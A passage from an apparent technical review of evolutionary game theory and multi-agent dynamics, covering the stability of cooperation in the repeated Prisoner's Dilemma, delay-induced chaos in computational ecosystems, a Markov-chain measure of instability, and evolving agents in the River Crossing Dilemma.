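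Repetition helps sustain cooperation only if the end is uncertain. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If each round is instead followed by another with probability w, a player who earns 3 in every round expects a total of 3/(1 − w), or 30 when w = 0.9.

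### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, describes two computer tournaments he held to find a good way to play. In the first, 14 programs and one that moved at random played games of 200 rounds against one another. The simplest program, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It averaged 504 points per game. Two players who always cooperate would get 600 each. The eight programs that were never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds, averaged between 472 and 504. The best of the others averaged 401.

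The second tournament drew 62 programs from entrants who had read an analysis of the first, and tit-for-tat still won. A more lenient program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second. One reason was an entry named TESTER. It defects in the first round and returns to cooperating if its partner retaliates, but otherwise it defects every other round. TESTER never defects twice in a row, so the lenient program never retaliates against it.

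Axelrod then simulated later tournaments in which programs multiplied in proportion to their scores. One program that exploited weak opponents spread for about 200 generations, shrank as those opponents disappeared, and was extinct by generation 1,000. Tit-for-tat led throughout and was still growing. But no new programs could enter, so the simulation did not test tit-for-tat against mutants.

Axelrod proved mathematically that no lone newcomer can earn more than the members of a tit-for-tat population if w is at least 2/3. Because tit-for-tat remembers only one round, the best ways to exploit it are to defect every time or every other time. With w = 0.9, these strategies earn 14 and 26.3 against tit-for-tat, while two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. However, the proof doesn't rule out a newcomer that earns the same as everyone else.

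### From drift to collapse

An unconditional cooperator, which cooperates whatever its partner does, is a newcomer of this kind. With w = 0.9, the expected totals are:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat earns | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Unconditional cooperator earns | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector earns | 14 | 50 | 10 |

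As long as nobody defects, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players behave identically, so their shares change only by neutral drift. Suppose one unconditional cooperator appears among 99 tit-for-tat players, and at each step a copy of one randomly chosen agent replaces another. Drift is equally likely to raise or lower the number of unconditional cooperators, so the expected number stays at 1. If p is the chance that their number reaches 45 before it reaches zero, then 45p = 1, so p is 1 in 45. Most unconditional cooperators that appear this way will have their descendants die out before reaching 45, but if new ones keep appearing, the descendants of one will eventually reach it.

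Now suppose a defector appears when a share c of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest plays tit-for-tat. On average it earns

50c + 14(1 − c) = 14 + 36c.

Everyone else earns 30, so the defector does better if c exceeds 16/36, or about 44 per cent. For other values of w, the tipping point is 1 − 1/(2w), so even if the game almost never ended, defectors could invade once half the population cooperated unconditionally.

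An invasion doesn't always lead to a takeover. Defectors spread by exploiting unconditional cooperators, who earn 0 from them while tit-for-tat players earn 9. The ratio of tit-for-tat players to unconditional cooperators, u, therefore rises during the invasion. If v is the ratio of defectors to unconditional cooperators, the replicator equation gives

dv/du = (20 − 16u + 10v)/(9u),

which has the solution

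v = 16u − 2 + K·u^(10/9).

The starting mix determines the constant K. Defectors take over if K is positive, but if K is negative, the last term eventually outweighs the others and v falls back to zero, so they die out. When the first defectors are very rare, K is positive only if u starts below 1/8, which means that unconditional cooperators make up more than 8/9 (about 89 per cent) of the population. If unconditional cooperators start at 60 per cent, the defectors peak at about 21 per cent and then disappear, leaving roughly 26 per cent unconditional cooperators and 74 per cent tit-for-tat players. Regularly introducing a few defectors can therefore protect cooperation, because early invasions remove unconditional cooperators before drift makes them common enough for defectors to take over.

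The 44 per cent figure applies only to agents that defect in every round. An agent could instead defect in the first round and cooperate in the second, as TESTER does. It would then cooperate for the rest of the game if its partner retaliated, and defect for the rest of the game if not. This agent earns 29.3 against tit-for-tat and 48.2 against an unconditional cooperator, so it can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed about 4 per cent.

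### Why no strategy is permanently safe

A pure strategy never chooses at random. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every pure strategy in this game, not only tit-for-tat, lacks evolutionary stability.

*Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) illustrates the argument with a case that doesn't need drift. Mutation maintains a few "suspicious" tit-for-tat players, which defect in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. Against one of these, an ordinary tit-for-tat player falls into alternating retaliation and earns 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, for a total of 23.7 at w = 0.9. A lenient player, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, earns 0 once and then 3 in every round, for a total of 27. Ordinary and lenient players all earn 30 against each other and their own kind,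 so the lenient strategy spreads. A suspicious player earns 32 against a lenient one, so suspicious players then start to spread too.

Something similar can happen to any pure strategy. A mutant can behave exactly like the established strategy when the two meet, and differ only in how it responds to moves that neither of them makes. A third strategy that does make those moves can then give the mutant an advantage. The proof assumes that players never make mistakes and that another round is likely enough (w > 1/3 with these payoffs).

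García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved a stronger result about what they call indirect invasions. In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant drifts into the population and creates an advantage for a second mutant that could not have invaded alone. If w is large enough, every equilibrium is open to such an invasion. The result covers all deterministic strategies, however long their memory, and finite mixtures of them, but it assumes that players make no mistakes.

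Some of these paths lead out of defection. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) give the example of a population of unconditional defectors. Suspicious tit-for-tat is neutral there because its partners never cooperate, so it always defects too. A mutant that cooperates twice before copying its partner earns 27 against a suspicious player and 8.1 against an unconditional defector at w = 0.9, while everyone else earns 10. It can therefore invade once suspicious players exceed about 10 per cent of the population. For these particular strategies, a population needs less drift to leave defection than to enter it.

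García and van Veelen also simulated evolution with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and w = 0.75. Each strategy was a set of rules that mutation could lengthen without limit, and each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating per generation. The populations cycled between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80 per cent of the transitions in populations of more than 500 agents, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. More sophisticated strategies would not end the cycles, since the proof covers them too. García and van Veelen conclude that the level of cooperation depends more on which mutants tend to appear.

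### What mistakes change

These proofs rely on ties, which mistakes can break, as Boyd himself showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*. If players always have some chance of making a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes eventually produce every such sequence, so a mutant that responds differently to any of them does worse. But unconditional defection also meets this condition, so mistakes can stabilize defection as well as cooperation.

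Another way to break the ties is to lower the payoffs of more complex strategies slightly, since copying a partner requires memory and always defecting does not. *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019) finds that with these small penalties, mutants can invade a population of unconditional defectors only if they exceed a certain minimum share. It also finds that every cooperative equilibrium is vulnerable to indirect invasion.

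Tit-for-tat fails Boyd's test. If two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating. From the next round on, the other player earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 26.3 at w = 0.9. An unconditional cooperator would ignore the mistake and earn 30. Selection therefore favours unconditional cooperators in a population of tit-for-tat players that make occasional mistakes, so they can spread without drift. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, calculated the long-run result for large populations with rare mutations, in an endless game with occasional mistakes. The population spent almost all its time at tit-for-tat when the only other strategy was unconditional defection, but almost all its time defecting once they added unconditional cooperation.

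A rule called win-stay, lose-shift avoids both problems. A player following it repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by accident, it earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so they return to cooperation. Against an unconditional cooperator, however, the accidental defector keeps earning 5 and keeps defecting. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund explain in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) that this exploitation prevents unconditional cooperators from undermining the population.

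Nowak and Sigmund discovered how well this rule does through simulations in 1992, which Brembs reviews. They started with 99 random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat, all equally common. Each strategy had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. The game was endless, so first moves did not matter, and the probabilities allowed for mistakes. Strategies close to unconditional defection multiplied first, by exploiting those that cooperated too readily. When there were none left to exploit, strategies close to tit-for-tat displaced the defectors, because they still earned well from one another. Finally, a more forgiving version called generous tit-for-tat took over, which cooperates after about a third of its partner's defections.

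In 1993, Nowak and Sigmund let strategies respond to both players' last moves and introduced a random mutant about every 100 generations. In one run, defectors dominated until generation 92,000, when a strategy close to tit-for-tat invaded and generous tit-for-tat replaced it. More forgiving strategies then drifted in and defection returned. Tit-for-tat invaded again, but this time a strategy close to win-stay, lose-shift replaced it and was still in place at generation 10 million. More than 80 per cent of the 40 runs ended with a strategy like win-stay, lose-shift.

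That is a long time, but these strategies responded only to the previous round. A population can look more stable than it is when a model includes only a limited set of strategies. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* acknowledges this about the stable equilibria in its own model.

The stability of win-stay, lose-shift also depends on the payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs, an unconditional defector alternately earns 5 and 1 against it, for an average of 3. Two win-stay, lose-shift players earn the same from each other, so these payoffs lie on the boundary where the strategy stops being safe. According to Brembs, a slightly less forgiving version, which returns to cooperation after mutual defection 99.5 per cent of the time, is stable against unconditional defectors. *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* found no dominant strategy for Axelrod's payoffs. Almost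 every strategy could invade some others and be invaded itself.

Imhof and colleagues used a simpler version of the game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. When selection is weak, win-stay, lose-shift prevails over unconditional defection if b/c is above 3. Adding tit-for-tat lowers this threshold to 2, because tit-for-tat invades the defectors first. With 10,000 agents and c = 1, defection made up 92 per cent of the long-run distribution at b = 2, while win-stay, lose-shift made up 96.5 per cent at b = 2.5. Tit-for-tat never exceeded 2 per cent in these calculations.

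### How much of the time a population cooperates

A population in which cooperation always collapses eventually may still cooperate most of the time. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that finite populations cycled from unconditional defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back. The population could spend nearly all its time at tit-for-tat because it passed through the other stages quickly. In their 2007 work, the same three strategies led to near-permanent defection, so the outcome depends heavily on players' mistakes and other details of the model.

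More mutation can increase cooperation. When strategies remember only the previous round, high levels of cooperation usually require a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) above 2. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) found that at intermediate mutation rates a ratio barely above 1 is enough. One reason is that mutation keeps the population diverse, which makes defection less stable.

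In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund simulated simple strategies that depend only on the previous round, with a small, steady inflow of mutants. Cooperation rose and fell, sometimes in regular cycles and sometimes chaotically. Adding generous tit-for-tat greatly increased overall cooperation.

### When the payoffs evolve too

So far the payoffs have been fixed. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let them evolve in simulated populations of 100. The game is endless, with no discounting, and players make no mistakes beyond the randomness in their strategies. A player gains B when its partner cooperates and pays C when it cooperates itself. Mutations can change a player's strategy, or its B and C together, according to

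B = 1.25C + 1.75.

The populations start at C = 1 and B = 3. If only strategies evolve, cooperation quickly becomes common. If payoffs also evolve, cooperators with a larger B and C spread at first, because they gain more from mutual cooperation. But each increase lowers the ratio B/C, which narrows the range of cooperative strategies that can resist defectors.

By Stewart and Plotkin's formulas, win-stay, lose-shift resists invasion only while B/C is above 2, so it becomes vulnerable when C passes 2.33. A tit-for-tat player that forgives a third of defections does so only while the ratio is above 1.5, so it becomes vulnerable when C passes 7. By then the reward for mutual cooperation, B − C, has risen from 2 to 3.5. In the simulations, defectors took over even as this reward kept growing, and the average payoff often fell.

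The collapse depends on how benefits and costs are linked. Cooperation survives if mutations raise the benefit without changing the cost. It becomes more common if costs rise faster than benefits, although the reward for cooperating then falls. If exploited cooperators can evolve to recover part of what they lose, the payoffs eventually stop forming a prisoner's dilemma, and members of the population take turns cooperating and defecting.

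### Neighbours and partners

Cooperation recovers more easily when agents tend to meet others who use the same strategy. Suppose a few tit-for-tat players enter a population of unconditional defectors and play a share r of their games with one another. With Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, each earns 30r + 9(1 − r), which beats the defectors' 10 once r exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. At w = 0.5, r must exceed 1/5.

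The same clustering does much less to prevent the collapse. If a defector plays 5 per cent of its games with other defectors, it can still invade once unconditional cooperators exceed 47 per cent, compared with 44 per cent under random meeting. To keep defectors out of a population of only unconditional cooperators, r would have to be at least one half. A little clustering therefore helps mainly by shortening the periods of defection. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012), which allowed an unlimited range of strategies, fits this result, since it found that repetition combined with a little clustering favours high levels of cooperation.

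The freedom to change partners can help or harm cooperation. Tit-for-tat cannot punish a defector that has already left. Brembs describes a model by Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar in which defectors leave as soon as their partner stops cooperating, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Let τ be the average time it takes to find a new partner and Θ the average time that cooperating pairs stay together, both measured in rounds. Cooperation is stable only if

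Θ > 2τ/(τ − 1).

Cooperation is stable only if pairs last more than 2.2 rounds when a search takes 10 rounds, or more than 4 rounds when a search takes 2. If a search takes 1 round or less, cooperation is never stable. Cooperators can also watch others and defect from the start against anyone they have seen defect. Brembs reports that this outperforms ordinary tit-for-tat only when partners are unlikely to meet again and defectors are common, and that it reduces the number of roaming defectors without eliminating them.

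Cooperators benefit if they can leave defectors. *Repeated games with partner choice* points out that when some agents leave their partners, the mix of agents looking for a partner can differ from that of the whole population. Suppose half the agents are defectors, everyone leaves a defecting partner after one round, and cooperating pairs last 10 rounds on average. If finding a new partner takes no time, defectors make up about 76 per cent of those looking for one. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperators earn about 2.3 per round and defectors about 2.0. But when defectors are rare, nearly everyone they meet is a cooperator, so they earn close to 5 per round while cooperators earn 3. Partner choice therefore keeps defectors from taking over but does not remove them.

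## Programs that share computers: delayed information, diversity and a measure of instability

A population can also become unstable because its members react to conditions that have already changed. Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center studied this problem in computer networks with no central scheduler, which they called computational ecosystems. Each program in such a network decides for itself which machine or database to use, and often slows it down for the others. Huberman and Hogg introduced their model in 1988 and developed it with Jeffrey Kephart in 1989. They gave a later account in a chapter of *1992 Lectures in Complex Systems*, edited by Nadel and Stein (1993).

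Leaving the choice to the programs can work well. The Xerox group built Spawn, a system in which programs bid for processor time on a network of workstations. With four tasks and nine machines of two types, prices kept fluctuating but stayed near a rough equilibrium, and the ratio of the two types' prices closely matched the ratio of their speeds. When a high-priority task arrived on a network running low-priority jobs, it outbid them and briefly spread across many machines. But Huberman and Hogg warned that programs that tried to anticipate future loads could destabilise such a system.

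### How old information causes overshooting

Suppose that many programs choose between two machines, and let f be the share using machine 1. Each program reconsiders its choice at random moments, on average α times per unit of time, and picks the machine that seems to offer the higher payoff, such as faster completion of its task. The payoffs G₁ and G₂ depend on how many programs use each machine. Each program sees these payoffs after a delay τ, with a random error in each. The standard deviation of this error, σ, measures the program's uncertainty.

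If ρ is the probability that a program picks machine 1 when it reconsiders, then in a large population

df/dt = α(ρ − f), where ρ = ½[1 + erf((G₁ − G₂)/(2σ))].

The second formula uses the payoffs from a time τ ago. The function erf rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so ρ is one half when the machines look equally good and approaches 1 when machine 1 looks much better.

With two identical machines, the equilibrium is an even split. Suppose that near this equilibrium, each extra percentage point of programs on machine 1 lowers ρ by k points. If k is 2 and 51 per cent of programs use machine 1, only 48 per cent of those that reconsider will choose it. Without a delay, the split returns to even, because ρ rises as f falls and the two meet at 50 per cent.

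With a delay much longer than the time between decisions, f falls to 48 per cent before any program learns that machine 1 is no longer crowded. The programs then overcorrect repeatedly, and f swings to roughly 54, 42 and then 66 per cent. The swings stop growing only when nearly all the programs crowd onto one machine and then the other, with f alternating between about 1 and 99 per cent. If k is below 1, each swing is smaller than the last, so the population settles however long the delay.

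### The exact threshold

For shorter delays, let x be the distance of f from equilibrium. Close to equilibrium, the model becomes

dx/dt = −αx(t) − αk·x(t − τ).

At the edge of instability, a small disturbance neither grows nor shrinks, so x follows a steady wave, cos(ωt). Substituting this wave into the equation and matching the cosine and sine terms gives two conditions:

cos(ωτ) = −1/k and ω = αk·sin(ωτ) = α√(k² − 1).

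The first has no solution if k is below 1, which confirms that such a population is stable at any delay. For k above 1, combining the two gives the longest delay the equilibrium can withstand:

τ = arccos(−1/k) / (α√(k² − 1)).

With k = 2 and α = 1, this is 2.094/1.732, or about 1.21. A disturbance dies away without overshooting if the delay is less than about 0.16, and in shrinking swings if the delay is between 0.16 and 1.21. If the delay is longer than 1.21, the swings grow until the flattening of the response limits them. At the threshold, a full swing lasts three times the delay, or about 3.6 units of time.

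If programs reconsider twice as often (α doubles), the longest safe delay halves, because more programs switch before news of the earlier switches arrives. A stronger reaction to crowding also shortens this delay, to about 0.36 at k = 5.

Uncertainty about the payoffs reduces instability. For identical machines, k equals D/(2σ√π), where D is how fast machine 1's advantage falls as f rises, so doubling the uncertainty σ halves k. Programs that judge the payoffs less accurately spread their choices more evenly and are less likely to rush to the same machine. *Beliefs and Cooperation* describes the same effect in small groups whose members decide whether to cooperate. Enough uncertainty can stabilise certain groups regardless of the delay.

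This stability has a price when the machines differ, because uncertainty also pulls the equilibrium towards an even split. In the main example in Nadel and Stein, the payoffs are

G₁ = 4 + 7f − 5.333f² and G₂ = 4 + 3f.

Both payoffs equal 6.25 when 75 per cent of programs use resource 1, and no other split gives a higher average. With σ = 0.25 and no delay, the population instead settles at about 70 per cent, where the average payoff is only slightly lower, at 6.23.

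### From swings to chaos

In this example k is 3.41 at equilibrium, so with α = 1 the population becomes unstable at a delay of about 0.57. As the delay increases further, f first swings regularly and then becomes chaotic. At a delay of 10, f moves unpredictably and spends little time near the best split, which lowers overall performance.

The shape of the payoffs matters as well as the delay. Programs on resource 1 initially help one another, as they might by leaving behind useful index links in a shared database, and crowding outweighs this benefit only later. As f rises from 0 to 37.5 per cent, ρ therefore rises from 50 to 98 per cent. It then falls almost to zero as f approaches 100 per cent. The steep parts of this curve drive similar histories apart, while the hump brings very different ones back together, and repeating both is a common route to chaos. If ρ only ever fell with crowding,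 a theorem that John Mallet-Paret and George Sell proved in 1996 would rule out chaos in a model with a single delay, though the population could still oscillate. (Delay isn't necessary for chaos in general, as the rock-paper-scissors learners of Sato and colleagues showed.)

### Rewarding the programs that do well

Hogg and Huberman found a way to end the chaos without central control, which they published in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991). They allowed several types of program, and let the types that earned more become more common. If fₛ is the share of type s and ηₛ is the fraction of the population's total payoff that this type earns, then

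dfₛ/dt = γ(ηₛ − fₛ),

where γ is the rate at which rewards change the population. A type grows if it earns more than its share, so this is the replicator equation with a different speed.

The types differed in how they dealt with the delay. All received information 10 time units old, but each assumed that the system repeated itself with a certain period. A program that assumed a period of 22 would add an extra delay of 12, so that it used information 22 units old. If the system did repeat with that period, the old information would match the present exactly.

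Hogg and Huberman included types of program with extra delays from 0 to 40. The population was chaotic at first, then settled into a steady state at the same equilibrium that programs with no delay would have reached. When they disturbed the population later, it quickly returned to that equilibrium. The types that had grown most had extra delays of 12, 26 and 34, which matched swings with periods of 22, 36 and 44. In runs with a narrower range of extra delays, the population kept oscillating.

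### Why a mixture of delays helps

When f swings, programs with different delays react to different points of the swing. Some leave machine 1 because their information shows it as crowded, while others join it because theirs shows it as empty, so their reactions partly cancel. In the equation for small disturbances, x(t − τ) is replaced by its average over all the delays in the population, which swings less than x does.

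The benefit of varied delays can outweigh the harm from older information. With k = 2 and α = 1, a population in which every program has a delay of 2 is unstable. If the delays are spread evenly between 2 and 10, small disturbances die out, even though the average delay is three times as long.

Rewards can stabilise a population with a narrower range of delays than an even mixture needs. In Hogg and Huberman's example with α = 1, an even mixture of extra delays from 0 to 40 would still have been unstable by the stability condition in Nadel and Stein, and the range would have had to extend to about 68. The rewards stabilised the population with delays from 0 to 40 because they concentrated it on the useful ones.

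A fixed mixture could also keep the population stable as long as conditions did not change. But machines crash and workloads vary, so Huberman and Hogg preferred a mixture that could keep adapting.

### When diversity fails to keep the peace

How rewards are shared affects whether the population finds a stable mixture. When Hogg and Huberman made rewards proportional to the square of performance, the population settled faster. But when they gave everything to roughly the top tenth of performers, it never settled. A program that has matched its delay to a swing does well while few others do the same. If all the rewards go to such programs, they soon become too common to keep their advantage.

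A population that has settled may become unstable again, because rewards stop favouring useful delays once the swings end. When f is constant, old information is as good as new, so every delay earns the same. The mixture then changes by neutral drift, much as unconditional cooperators drift into a population of tit-for-tat players. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, simulated 2,000 programs with delays of 0, 3 and 5. The population was calm for long periods, but occasionally the mixture drifted into an unstable region and set off a burst of swings. Some delays then earned more than others again, which brought the mixture back. Bursts were more frequent but shorter when programs switched delays at a rate of 0.2 rather than 0.01.

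Suppose a share q of the programs has current information. These programs strengthen the pull towards equilibrium from 1 to 1 + kq, while the rest can push against it with a strength of at most k(1 − q). The equilibrium is therefore stable if q is above (k − 1)/(2k), however delayed the other programs' information is. Youssefmir and Huberman used the same payoffs as Hogg and Huberman, so k was 3.41. No burst could start while more than about 35 per cent of programs had current information, but nothing stopped the share from drifting below that level.

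Keeping a few programs of every type is not enough to prevent the bursts. In runs with 5,000 programs, Youssefmir and Huberman kept at least five programs using each strategy, and the bursts still occurred. Random switching could cause more bursts, since it pushes the population towards an equal mixture of strategies, which may be unstable. A larger population helped less than one would expect from the usual averaging of random errors.

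The effect of diversity also depends on how the programs differ. In *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems*, Thomas and Sycara (1998) compared giving programs different preferences between resources with giving them different costs of switching. They proved that, with infinitely many programs, varied preferences move the equilibrium and guarantee a worse result, while varied switching costs guarantee convergence without moving the equilibrium. Varied switching costs presumably help because a small difference in payoff then causes only a few programs to switch.

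Another remedy slows the reaction without adding diversity. In *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments*, Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues (2004) extended the model to many resources and reported that an exponential filter, which blends each new value with earlier ones, improved stability.

There is also evidence that rising diversity can precede instability. *Bounded strategic reasoning explains crisis emergence in multi-agent market games* (2022) studied a game in which agents decide whether to enter a market. An increase in the diversity of their beliefs predicted that volatility would rise, then fall, then swing further before settling after about ten periods. Diverse beliefs are therefore not enough to stabilize a system. In Hogg and Huberman's model, diversity helps because the agents' different reactions cancel out, whereas agents with different beliefs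 about a market may simply be changing their minds.

### Measuring instability

The equations above give a clear test of stability only because the model is simple. Engineers also need a test for large systems that depend on chance. In *Digital Ecosystems*, De Wilde and Briscoe (2007) wanted such a test for networks in which small businesses would share evolving software services, to help predict a system's behaviour before it was deployed.

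They built on the definition by Chli, De Wilde and colleagues, under which a system is stable when its state converges to an equilibrium distribution. The definition treats the system as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. If a chain has finitely many states, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period, its distribution over states always converges. Programs that act on delayed information don't fit this description unless the current state includes the recent history, because their next move depends on the past.

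For populations that evolve, De Wilde and Briscoe added a "dead" state for agents that selection has removed, and required that some states be more likely than others in the long run. They then defined a degree of instability,

δ = −Σ p·log_N(p),

where p is the long-run probability of a state, N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over all of them. This is the entropy of the probabilities, scaled so that it is 0 when the system is certain to be in one state and would be 1 if all states were equally likely.

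Take a market that is calm with probability 0.9 each day and in panic with probability 0.1. With two states, the logarithm has base 2, and

δ = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47.

At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, δ falls to 0.08.

De Wilde and Briscoe tested the measure on their simulated agents. Each agent had several attributes with values from 1 to 100, and its fitness was 1/(1 + d), where d was its total mismatch with the user's request. They grouped populations by the fitness of their best agent, so two populations could be in the same state even if their other members differed. Across 10,000 runs, no population contained the best possible agent before generation 178, and all of them did from generation 482. δ was therefore 0 at generation 1,000, which they used to approximate the infinite future.

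Instability appeared only when mutation was very frequent. At a mutation rate of 70 per cent, δ was between 0.08 and 0.16, and at 80 per cent and above it approached 0.5. Changing how often agents exchanged parts had little effect. A population could keep changing even when δ was 0. At generation 1,000, one population of 323 agents still contained several kinds, because mutation kept producing new ones.

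### A population that settles into failure

The measure gives a perfect score to a population that has failed permanently. The populations without mutation, which were stuck far from the best solution, also had a δ of 0. An extinct population would score 0 as well, since every agent would be in the dead state with probability 1.

δ also does not distinguish mostly good conditions from mostly bad ones. If the market above were in panic nine days out of ten instead of one, δ would still be 0.47. Nor does δ depend on how long each condition lasts. Suppose a calm market has a 0.1 per cent chance of panicking each day, and a panicking market has a 0.9 per cent chance of recovering. The market is still calm 90 per cent of the time in the long run, but an average panic lasts 111 days instead of about one.

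The value of δ also depends on how the analyst counts the states. If an analyst gave the market model two extra states that never occur, N would rise from 2 to 4 and δ would halve to 0.23, although the market had not changed. Values of δ are therefore hard to compare between systems.

De Wilde and Briscoe suggest taking performance into account by multiplying the probability of each bad state, once the probabilities have converged, by the harm it does and adding up the results. If a day of panic does 10 units of harm, the expected harm per day is 1 unit for the market that panics one day in ten and 9 units for the one that panics nine days in ten. In *Self-Organisation of Evolving Agent Populations in Digital Ecosystems*, Briscoe and De Wilde (2012) also treat diversity as a property of its own, which they define relative to what users request.

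Expected cost calculated from the long-run limit can still mislead if convergence takes too long. *Persistence of nonoptimal strategies* (Ceccatto and Huberman, 1989) found that computational ecosystems can stay in a poor state for so long that it is effectively stable, then move to the best state extremely fast. Suppose a population has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of escaping from a poor state and never returns. Its long-run probability of success is 1, so its expected cost in the limit is zero. After 1,000 generations, however, there is still a 99.9 per cent chance that it is in the poor state.

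## Two evolving agents that must cross the same river

The programs in Huberman and Hogg's model had old information about how crowded each machine was. Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis, in *Beyond Goal-Rationality*, studied agents that have no information about one another, not even that the others exist. Such an agent cannot tell a change caused by another agent from a change in the environment itself. Components of large technical systems are often in this position, because their designers cannot know everything that will eventually run alongside them.

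The agents can then interfere with each other only through the environment. Some researchers use "interference" only for harm, but Barnes and colleagues also count help. In the extreme case, an agent becomes dependent, meaning it can no longer reach its goal through its own actions.

Their test is a computer game called the River Crossing Dilemma, which they introduced in 2019. It extends a 2007 task by Edward Robinson and colleagues, in which a single agent had to learn to bridge a river.

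### The grid and the payoffs

The game takes place on a 19 by 19 grid, with a river down the middle and four stones on each bank. Two agents start in opposite corners, and each has two resources to collect, one on each side of the river. An agent that steps into the water drowns. The river is deep enough that a crossing takes two stones in the same cell, but either agent can use the crossing once it is built.

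An agent's fitness p depends on the number of resources it collects, r, and the number of stones it places in the river itself, s:

p = r/2 − 0.1 × s(s + 1)/2 − f,

where f is 1 if the agent drowns and 0 otherwise. The middle term makes each stone more expensive than the last. The first costs 0.1 and the second 0.2, so placing two costs 0.3.

An agent that builds the whole bridge and collects both resources earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is the most it can earn alone. If each agent places one stone, both earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An agent that crosses a bridge the other built alone earns 1.0, while the builder earns 0.7. Barnes and colleagues call this exploitation, although the exploiting agent cannot intend it.

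The solution is hard to find by small improvements. An agent that collects only the resource on its own side has a fitness of 0.5. If it also places one stone in the river, its fitness falls to 0.4, and with two it falls to 0.2. Its fitness rises to 0.7 only if it places both stones, crosses and collects the second resource. A partner can remove much of this obstacle by placing one stone, because the agent's first stone then completes the bridge and can raise its fitness from 0.5 straight to 0.9.

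The payoffs also suggest how two adapting agents will divide the work. Suppose each agent either builds, adding whatever stones are missing, or waits for a bridge to appear. Two builders earn 0.9 each, and two who wait earn 0.5 each. The game has the same payoff structure as Hawk-Dove, with waiting as Hawk. If a share q of possible partners waits, waiting earns 1 − 0.5q on average and building earns 0.9 − 0.2q. Waiting is therefore better when q is below one third, and building is better when q is above it.

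In a single population, this would produce a stable mixture of building and waiting. But here the two agents come from separate populations, and each meets only agents from the other. If waiting is slightly rarer in the second population than it would be in that mixture, it spreads in the first. That gives building a greater advantage in the second, so waiting becomes even rarer there. The two populations diverge until one builds and the other waits.

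### How an agent moves and evolves

Each agent has a controller with two parts. The first is a small neural network that determines what the agent approaches or avoids. Its six inputs are yes-or-no facts: whether the agent is standing on grass, a resource, water or a stone, whether it is carrying a stone, and whether half a bridge exists anywhere in the river. Four hidden neurons connect these inputs to three outputs, one each for resources, stones and water. Each output makes the agent approach that kind of object, avoid it or ignore it.

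The second part turns these decisions into a landscape over the grid. Objects to approach become peaks, whose height spreads outwards and fades with distance, and objects to avoid become pits. At each step, the agent moves to the highest of the eight neighbouring cells, choosing at random if several are equally high. The second part is fixed, so only the first network evolves.

To build a bridge, the network must make the agent approach stones and avoid water when it is empty-handed, and approach water when it is carrying a stone. The agent automatically picks up a stone when it walks onto one and drops it into the river when it reaches the bank. The input for a half-built bridge turns on no matter which agent placed the first stone, so an agent whose behaviour depends on this input responds to its partner's stones exactly as it responds to its own.

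Evolution starts with 25 networks whose connection weights are random. In each generation, three of them attempt the task, with up to 500 steps each. An offspring of the best two then replaces the worst. The offspring usually inherits each block of weights whole from one parent, and every weight then changes by a small random amount. Agents do not learn during an attempt. When two agents share the grid, two populations of 25 evolve side by side, and a name such as "agent B" refers to a whole population. Except where noted, a population's fitness is that of its best member.

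### Ten successful agents meet a partner

In the first experiments, ten agents evolved alone for 500,000 generations. All ten had learned to build a bridge by generation 50,000, and they kept the skill. They were unusually successful, since only 23 of 100 agents reached the goal alone in a later experiment with the same number of generations.

Barnes and colleagues then put these agents on the grid in pairs and stopped evolution, so their networks could not change. Agent B did better than before when paired with agent H, because it could use H's bridges. With agent G it became erratic and often failed, and with agent F it could not reach its goal at all. B's skill had worked for hundreds of thousands of generations, but it failed in these pairings because the partner changed the situations in which B had to use it.

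Next, the ten agents formed 30 pairs, which continued to evolve for 1.5 million generations. In every pair, at least one agent lost the ability to succeed alone. Most often, one agent built the bridge and the other exploited it, as the payoffs would suggest.

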